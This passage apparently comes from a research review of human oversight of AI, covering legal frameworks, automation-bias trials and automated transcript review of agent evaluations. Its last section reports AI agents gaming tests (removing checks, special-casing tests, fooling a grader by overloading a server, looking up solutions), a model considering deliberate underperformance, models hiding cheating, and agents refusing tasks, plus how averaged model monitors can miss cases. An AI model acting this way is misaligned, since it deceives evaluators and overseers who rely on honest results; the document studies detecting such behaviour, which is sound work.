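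*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds that people are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work satisfying. But it concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, because that depends on the setting. An auditor can therefore use the conditions to find the weakest part of a review, but not to decide whether the review passes.

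### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework from the 2025 seminar at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl, breaks these conditions into questions that an organisation can answer about a particular job. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she can act and whether the action is feasible, given its cost, effort and urgency.

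These questions are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. The chatbot might recommend a dose that is dangerous for a child. If the transcript is missing from the reviewer's files, she needs better records. If the dose is on page 30 of a transcript she skims, she needs more time or a better display. If she reads it but doesn't know it is dangerous, she needs medical training or a colleague who has it.

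Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she recognises inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A company that has tested only handovers lacks the evidence to promise synergy.

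The framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene. When the seminar's participants filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Two people who sign the same safety evaluation could make the same mistake if each assumes the other has read the transcripts.

### Article 22 GDPR and the presence of a human

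Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people when they are "based solely on automated processing". According to Baum and Laux, this wording concerns whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the overseer was effective. A bank employee who approves 300 automated credit refusals in an hour has arguably taken part in each decision, but 12 seconds per case is hardly enough time for effective oversight.

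Requiring only a human's presence also gives a company an incentive to add a token employee, because its decisions are then no longer "solely" automated and applicants lose the protection of Article 22. Requiring the overseer to be effective removes that incentive, since a token employee would add expense without any legal benefit.

In practice, the difference is probably smaller than the wording suggests. Green (2021) quotes official guidance on the GDPR under which a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. Baum and Laux mention the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Putting an employee at the last step therefore doesn't necessarily take the whole process outside Article 22.

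Neither article covers the review of a safety evaluation. But a line in a safety report stating that the results were "human reviewed" tells a reader only that a person was involved, which is all a presence test would require.

### What a sample of transcripts can reveal

Suppose that 10 of the chatbot's 10,000 test conversations contain a serious problem. The reviewer reads 300 transcripts at random and recognises 70% of the serious problems she sees. For each of the 10, there is a 3% chance that it is in her sample and a 70% chance that she then recognises it. The chance that she finds at least one is

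1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 19%.

The reviewer would find nothing in about four out of five samples of 300 transcripts. For a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, she would have to read about 3,700. At five minutes per transcript, the smaller review takes 25 hours and the larger one takes 308 hours, or almost eight working weeks, but both would be recorded as "human reviewed".

Better judgement alone wouldn't solve this. Even a reviewer who recognised every problem she saw would have only a 26% chance of success with 300 transcripts, because she would never see most of the problems.

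The formula also assumes that she misses problems independently, as she might when she is tired. But suppose all 10 problems are of the same kind, and there is a 30% chance that she doesn't know this kind of advice is dangerous. Then she will recognise either all the problems in her sample or none.

| Transcripts read | Reading time | Chance of finding a problem if she misses 30% at random | Chance if she has a 30% risk of a blind spot |
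|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 19% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 52% | 46% |
| 3,700 | 308 hours | 95% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | over 99.9% | 70% |

In the small sample, the two situations are almost indistinguishable. In the large one, the blind spot is decisive, and a second reviewer with different training would be a better use of money than further reading. (Random sampling isn't the only method, since an AI model can help select suspicious transcripts.)

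A reviewer who finds no serious problems can still report accurately what her sample supports. If she recognises 70% of such problems and finds none in 300 transcripts, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 140 of the 10,000 conversations contain one. This sounds much less reassuring than "no serious problems found", but it lets an executive decide whether more reading is worthwhile.

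### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, whose article is on NIST's reading list for Map 3.5, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that, on the available evidence, people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can more easily introduce a faulty or controversial algorithm if it promises that an official will check the results. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability by blaming that official.

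Research cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) suggests that putting a person in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may also make the results less accurate.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show empirically that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

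Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic about the evidence. They call the results mixed and cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors. They also describe a design in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Such results are compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency with a good design could use them as its evidence.

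A more difficult objection is that nobody may know how to produce the evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. If no trial is convincing, a duty to provide evidence amounts to a ban. A ban may be right for an algorithm that helps decide who goes to prison, but it is less clearly right where officials make worse decisions without the software, because the delay then harms people. A reasonable compromise would be to test the person and the software together against the procedure they would replace.

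Only part of Green's proposal applies to evaluation review. Before a developer cites human review as a reason to trust its safety evaluation, it could show how many planted flaws its reviewers find. Democratic approval is harder to transfer, because a private company doesn't usually need the public's consent to release a product.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

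One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, and wrongly shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps. They lacked what Sterz and colleagues would call epistemic access. A presidential commission acknowledged systemic problems but still wrote that without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

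Elish's analysis of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, is especially relevant to certification. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. The main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covered. Because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, only the pilots were left to blame.

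An AI system's certificate could have the same gap if evaluators test the system alone and assume that a competent person will catch its mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable medicine and a nurse who is blamed for not noticing. An evaluation reviewer could be blamed in the same way if, after a patient's death, an investigation found the warning sign in one of the 9,700 transcripts she had no time to read.

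Critics and later researchers have qualified the idea without rejecting it. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), researchers have explored it since the 1980s, though AI makes it relevant to more complex decisions. Blame also doesn't always fall on the operator. In the studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), how much participants blamed developers depended on how much control they thought the developers had over the AI system's decision. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for which the manufacturer was blamed. She also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside.

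*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that blaming an operator is unfair if the person could not practically have acted differently or did not adequately understand the situation. By that standard, some operators deserve part of the blame, such as a reviewer who had the transcripts, enough time and a veto but signed without reading anything. Flight 447 is harder to judge. Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but also that the system left them poorly placed to use either.

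Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their definitions. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that she is also effective if she has fitting intentions as well. A company that wants to hold its reviewer responsible therefore has to give her most of what she needs to do the job well.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't determine who is responsible, but a reviewer who believes her objections change nothing probably has less reason to read carefully.

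### Measurable signs of an effective review

Outsiders can't directly observe a reviewer's attention or motives, but they can ask for figures. The most direct figure is recall on planted errors, the same measure as the nurses' detection rate in the hospital example. They also need the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every transcript has a recall of 100%. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and they include only the kinds of error somebody thought of. If one transcript in 10 contains a planted error while one in 1,000 contains a real one, the trial probably keeps reviewers more alert than their daily work does.

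Time spent per item is most useful as a lower limit, since nobody can properly check a 6,000-word transcript in 20 seconds. Above that limit, it is a poor measure of how careful a review was, because an expert may need less time than a beginner and the software may keep counting while the reviewer is away. Averages are particularly misleading. A reviewer who studies 30 transcripts for 29 minutes each and clicks through another 270 in about seven seconds each still averages three minutes.

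The **rate of overrides** is how often a reviewer changes an automatic grade or rejects a conclusion. As with the hospital's nurses, a low rate doesn't show whether she is still checking. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, so a high rate doesn't prove diligence either.

Checking whether a reviewer's overrides were correct helps only if the check also includes the grades she left unchanged. Suppose she changes 20 grades and is right about 18 of them, or 90%. If 200 grades were originally wrong, she has corrected only 9% of the errors. Rechecking some of the unchanged grades would reveal this, though even experts may disagree about the right grade for difficult medical questions.

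The measure closest to a review's purpose is the number of **decisions changed**, meaning how often a review delayed a release, narrowed a safety claim or led to new tests. But a year without changes can be a good sign if developers fix problems beforehand because they expect the reviewer to find them. Baum and Laux likewise argue that an attentive overseer who chooses not to intervene is not idle, because she would have stopped a faulty output. A developer can also inflate the number by counting small wording changes, and a company with four releases a year has too few decisions for a meaningful rate.

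With so few cases, reading the file on each serious objection is more informative, because it can show who answered the objection, what changed and how long before the launch this happened. A company without such files could run a drill by inserting a serious flaw into an evaluation report without telling the reviewer or the executive who approves releases. The release stops only if the reviewer finds the flaw, reports it and gets the executive to act.

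## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems?

People catch some of an AI system's errors, but in experiments they also accept many wrong outputs and overturn correct ones. They do best at tasks they could do well without the system. Few researchers report a plain detection rate like the one in the hospital example. More often they compare how people perform with good advice, bad advice or no advice.

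### Overseeing a system known to discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not.

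In a summer 2023 experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. A third of them got advice from a fair model, a third from a generic model, and the rest decided alone. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had picked.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, while choosing at random between two applicants would match it 50% of the time. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Even this weak influence was enough to make them discriminate against women when the advice came from the generic models, which strongly favoured men. The fair models removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

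Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An overseer has to reject discriminatory recommendations and accept fair ones, but these professionals rejected both at about the same rate.

The researchers had told the participants that the generic model used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. But most participants would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, which gave them a financial reason not to correct the model. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

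*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the research centre's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it provides better evidence about people's motives than about their ability to spot errors.

### When a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. They compared people working with an AI system to whichever of the two did better alone. To combine accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

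g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation.

The combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). It did better than people alone (g = 0.64).

The average hides a large difference between tasks. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and also identified birds in photographs, with the same kind of AI advice:

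| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. The result is awkward for human oversight, because organisations usually buy systems they expect to outperform their staff.

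A worse average doesn't mean that the overseer catches nothing. The nurses in the hospital example caught 65% of the wrong rankings and wrongly changed 7.5% of the right ones. If the software gets 50 of 1,000 rankings wrong, about 18 of those errors remain, but the nurses add about 71 new ones. If it gets 200 wrong, 70 remain and the nurses add 60, which is a clear improvement. They break even when the software's error rate is

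0.075 ÷ (0.65 + 0.075) ≈ 10%.

Below that rate, the nurses increase the total number of errors. They may still reduce harm, since needlessly moving a patient up the queue makes others wait longer, while a missed heart attack can be fatal. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

The problem has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The earlier meta-analysis gave some reason to hope that better AI would solve the problem because, as *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out, it found no overall loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

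The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, in what they call a sanity check. Even if all 30 had been error-free, up to about 10% of the rest could contain an error.

### Doctors and planted errors

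Trials with planted errors come closer to measuring how well people catch them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

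| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because right suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. Better evidence comes from a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in the medical education paper *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Their accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with none.

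A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested the same problem with a language model. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Other physicians then graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

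The physicians given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with correct advice. If the groups scored equally on those three, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

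### Checking a chatbot's answers

Unlike doctors, who can draw on their training, people who have to assess a capable language model often lack specialist knowledge. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. They recruited 192 people online and gave them difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 was known to get 75% of the questions right, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time. Participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking with the model. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers.

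Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong but did not help overall. The two results are compatible. The model gets 25 out of 100 questions wrong, so someone who always agrees with it scores 75% without catching any errors. If the arguments help a person catch six more errors but also lead them to reject six correct answers, their total score stays the same. This could still be worthwhile for safety, for the same reason as in the hospital.

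In the second study, participants checked long answers by searching the web, and one group also had research guidance written by the model. The guidance didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is troubling for anyone who relies on diligence alone, since the participants had done what a careful reviewer is supposed to do. Their confidence presumably rose because they found many pages that agreed with the true parts of the answers.

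Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original success might be explained by people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy requires no skill at judging the model's arguments, and it works only while people know things the model doesn't.

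### What makes errors easy to miss

**Lack of expertise** is the best-supported reason people miss AI errors. The least experienced radiologists were most affected by wrong suggestions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. People also defer more when an output is hard to check independently, so an expert may defer as a novice would when the evidence needed to test a claim is missing.

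The role of **fluent wrong answers** is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified did not directly test whether a confident, well-written explanation makes an error more convincing, though NEJM Clinician writes of a "fluency trap". The radiologists went wrong after seeing only a suggested category, so automation bias can occur without a fluent explanation.

**Rare errors** are plausibly easier to miss, but these trials cannot measure that effect well because errors were common in them. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set for the 44 physicians were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions to the radiologists and a quarter of GPT-4's answers. Errors are often much rarer in daily use, where overseers are probably less alert, so the trials may overstate how many errors people catch in practice. But participants new to a system lack the months of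 experience that might teach them where it tends to fail.

Evidence on time pressure is also limited. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, but the researchers didn't vary the limit, so it is unknown how many more errors they would have found with half an hour.

AI can add to the workload of code reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which software proposed a fix whenever a reviewer commented on a colleague's code. Reviewers felt obliged to check the proposed fix as well as the original code. Total review time rose by 3%, though this could have been chance (p = 0.095). The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the proposals on reviewers' screens, but somebody still has to check the proposed fixes. Review time also doesn't show whether reviewers missed any defects.

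The order in which people review material can also affect which errors they catch. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If a team always presents transcripts in the same order, the last ones may therefore get a weaker check, no matter how many people read them. Shuffling the order for each reviewer is an easy way to avoid this.

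The remaining possible cause is **seeing the machine's answer first**. People may then adjust that answer slightly instead of forming their own. Researchers have tested having people answer before they see the machine's answer, with a surprising result.

### Judging before seeing the output

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and access to GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

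| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's analysis did not do measurably better than those who saw the analysis first. The overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

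This doesn't refute the case for judging first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice. The AI alone scored higher on average than either group, so relying on it was a good strategy, and resisting good advice would lower a physician's score. Testing whether an early judgement protects people from bad advice would require repeating the trial with planted errors. Even this trial showed some sign of the danger, since among the physicians who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis but fell in 8%.

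The AI in the trial also seems to have anchored on the physicians. When physicians judged first, the AI received their answers before producing its own supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. Getting two independent opinions therefore requires that neither the physician nor the AI see the other's answer until both have finished.

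### Training, explanations, critiques and warnings

The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, but they were still prone to automation bias. Since the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether they would have done worse without the training. The result is evidence against the idea that a short training video satisfies the AI Act's concern about automation bias.

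The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more over their own unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. This is a correlation, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment also had explanations, but the generic models still influenced them.

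An explanation supports the system's answer, while a **critique** identifies possible faults in it. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues provided both. It compared its own diagnoses with the physician's, marked where they disagreed and listed the evidence for and against each one. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who used an ordinary language model did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the difference, which is reasonable because physicians without AI scored almost the same in both trials. But they changed several things at once, so the critiques may have contributed a lot or very little. Recchia and colleagues' experiment isolated the idea better by presenting arguments for both answers, which helped only on questions the model got wrong.

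A **warning signal** produced the most encouraging result with planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

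Other models checked the recommendation, and the light showed the physicians where to look, so they didn't necessarily get better at finding errors by themselves. This is useful as long as those models detect the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even more reason to accept it. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so it can't show which helped.

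Two other ideas have less evidence. In the 2026 meta-analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment said they couldn't judge the AI or themselves because they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. This seems sensible, and it would be easy to test with planted errors because the organisers already know the right answers.

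### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

Measuring what share of errors people catch requires knowing which answers are wrong. In medicine, graders can agree closely if they have detailed criteria. The two physicians who graded the answers for Everett and colleagues reached an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. But they were grading written cases with an expert scoring guide, which makes agreement easier. Two doctors may accept the same facts about a chatbot's reply and still disagree on whether it warned the user urgently enough.

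When harmful outputs are rare, such disagreement is easy to overlook. Suppose two doctors each read the same 1,000 conversations and mark 20 as dangerous, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%. Most of that agreement is about harmless conversations, and two people who each marked 20 at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, gives a more sober result:

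kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A reviewer's measured detection rate then depends on whose labels serve as the answer key. A reviewer who flags exactly the 20 conversations that the first doctor marked has a detection rate of 100% by that doctor's labels and 50% by the second doctor's.

A majority vote among several doctors produces a single answer key but can discard the most valuable label. If only the paediatrician on a panel of five knows that a dose is dangerous for a small child, the other four outvote her. It is safer to record who disagreed and why, and to ask whether the doctors lacked information or weighed the risks differently. More information can settle the first kind of disagreement, but the second requires someone to decide how cautious the chatbot should be.

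### From single decisions to a whole evaluation

Nearly all of these participants judged one case at a time, usually in an artificial setting and soon after first meeting the system. Their task resembles operational oversight, but even for that, the results can't predict the detection rate at a particular hospital or bank. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are.

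Reviewing an evaluation differs from these tasks in ways that could make errors easier or harder to catch. Unlike the nurse or loan officer, who has a queue to get through, a reviewer may have days instead of minutes, can ask for the raw data, and knows that the job is to find faults. But the faults in an evaluation are often harder to see than a wrong diagnosis, because they may not appear on the screen as an output to accept or reject. For example, a reviewer may have to notice that nobody tested the chatbot in Spanish, that the evaluators dropped the failed runs, or that the conclusion covers teenagers when all the simulated users were adults.

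The findings on anchoring and expertise probably carry over to safety evaluation, since a reviewer who starts with the developer's conclusion is in much the same position as a radiologist who starts with a suggested category. But the radiologists' 45% and the physicians' 73% can't be used as estimates of how well people review safety evaluations.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take 20 finished evaluation reports with their transcripts, plant one serious flaw in each of 10, and give every report to several reviewers under realistic deadlines. They could vary whether reviewers see the developer's conclusion first and whether they can read the transcripts. False alarms on the other 10 reports would matter as much as the planted flaws that reviewers caught, although an apparent false alarm might be a real flaw that the original evaluators missed.

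## How do people and AI models share the review of evaluations?

In many evaluations, language models now search all the transcripts for problems, and people read mainly what the models flag. People still write the models' instructions, compare the models' judgements with their own and decide what the findings mean. The main risk is that the models miss a problem in a transcript, because people may then never read it.

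### Too much to read

Much of the growth comes from agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes an evaluation in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks 10 times. The evaluation produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about two years to read them all.

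Even a single run can be too long for one person to review. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote a paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 16 working weeks of reading. The agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would have missed most of the work.

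Reading only the final score is not enough, because the score can hide important differences in how a model behaved. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect examples in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project. OpenAI's model o3 considered answering badly on purpose in a capability test before answering honestly, and its score would have been the same if it had not considered this.

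### CAISI's transcript review tool

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for NIST. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes software that looks for cheating in tests, such as an agent copying the answer from the internet. It works as follows:

1. People write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has an "other" category for anything unforeseen.
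2. The software combines the rubric with the transcript and with facts about the task, including the original score and the intended solution.
3. Three different models review this material. For each kind of cheating they detect, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. They can also mark cases in which cheating led directly to success.
4. The software combines the three reviewers' ratings into one score. In its published results, CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5.
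5. People look up the messages and decide whether the agent really cheated.

Averaging three models' ratings makes the result less dependent on one model's mistakes, but it can hide a correct warning. If one model rates a case 10 and the other two rate it 1, the average is 4 and the case isn't counted, even if the 10 was correct. An evaluator who worries more about missed cases than false alarms could have a person read every transcript that any of the three models rates highly.

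The tool improved through repeated human checks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that it helped to start with "overzealous" model reviewers that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms but would never see cases the models had missed. Staff saved their own judgements so they could test later versions of the tool against them. Disagreements between the models often pointed to an unclear rule in the rubric.

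The models also needed more information than CAISI had expected. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had solved its task, and they mistook legitimate approaches for cheating until they received the intended solutions.

### The cheating it found

CAISI ran the tool on transcripts it had collected for other purposes and reported two kinds of cheating. One is solution contamination, in which the agent finds an answer it wouldn't have in real work. For example, some agents looked up published walkthroughs of a security exercise, and one downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair, which already included the fix.

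In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. For example, an agent was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular weakness, but it overloaded the server instead. It passed because the grader only checked whether the server had stopped responding.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss such infrequent behaviour. For example, someone who read 50 of the 498 transcripts at random would have a 59% chance of missing all five.

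Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On one benchmark, every model tried at least once to guess a secret code instead of solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded, so they were scored as ordinary failures. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. A reviewer therefore has to examine what an agent did as well as its explanation.

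CAISI's staff checked every successful case they reported. This check removes false alarms but does not catch cases the tool missed, and CAISI concedes there may be some.

CAISI was partly at fault, since it had never told the models not to look up solutions to the security exercises online. NIST (2025) still treats such cases as a measurement problem, whatever the model intended, because the test no longer measures what the evaluators think it does. CAISI has since clarified its rules and taken its coding tests offline. The clearer rules also reduced the tool's false alarms, because the reviewing models had better information about what the agent was allowed to do.

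### Seven steps for building such a tool

Other evaluators were building similar tools, but mostly described their methods in blog posts and internal reports. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings these practices together. Researchers from AISI, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR, Princeton and RAND worked on the paper. They call any automated method of detecting patterns in transcripts a scanner. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper's examples use Inspect Scout, free software that AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs.

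In the example used to illustrate the seven steps, models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked properly (step 1). They put the complete transcripts into a database (step 2) and read some by hand (step 3). In several, the agent had refused to continue because it considered part of the task "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

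The researchers therefore narrowed their question to refusals (step 4) and wrote instructions for a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal (step 5). With early versions of the instructions, the language model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript. The researchers then compared the language model's labels with human ones (step 6) and used the results to count each tested model's refusals (step 7). Refusals matter for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous task in a test can appear unable to do it.

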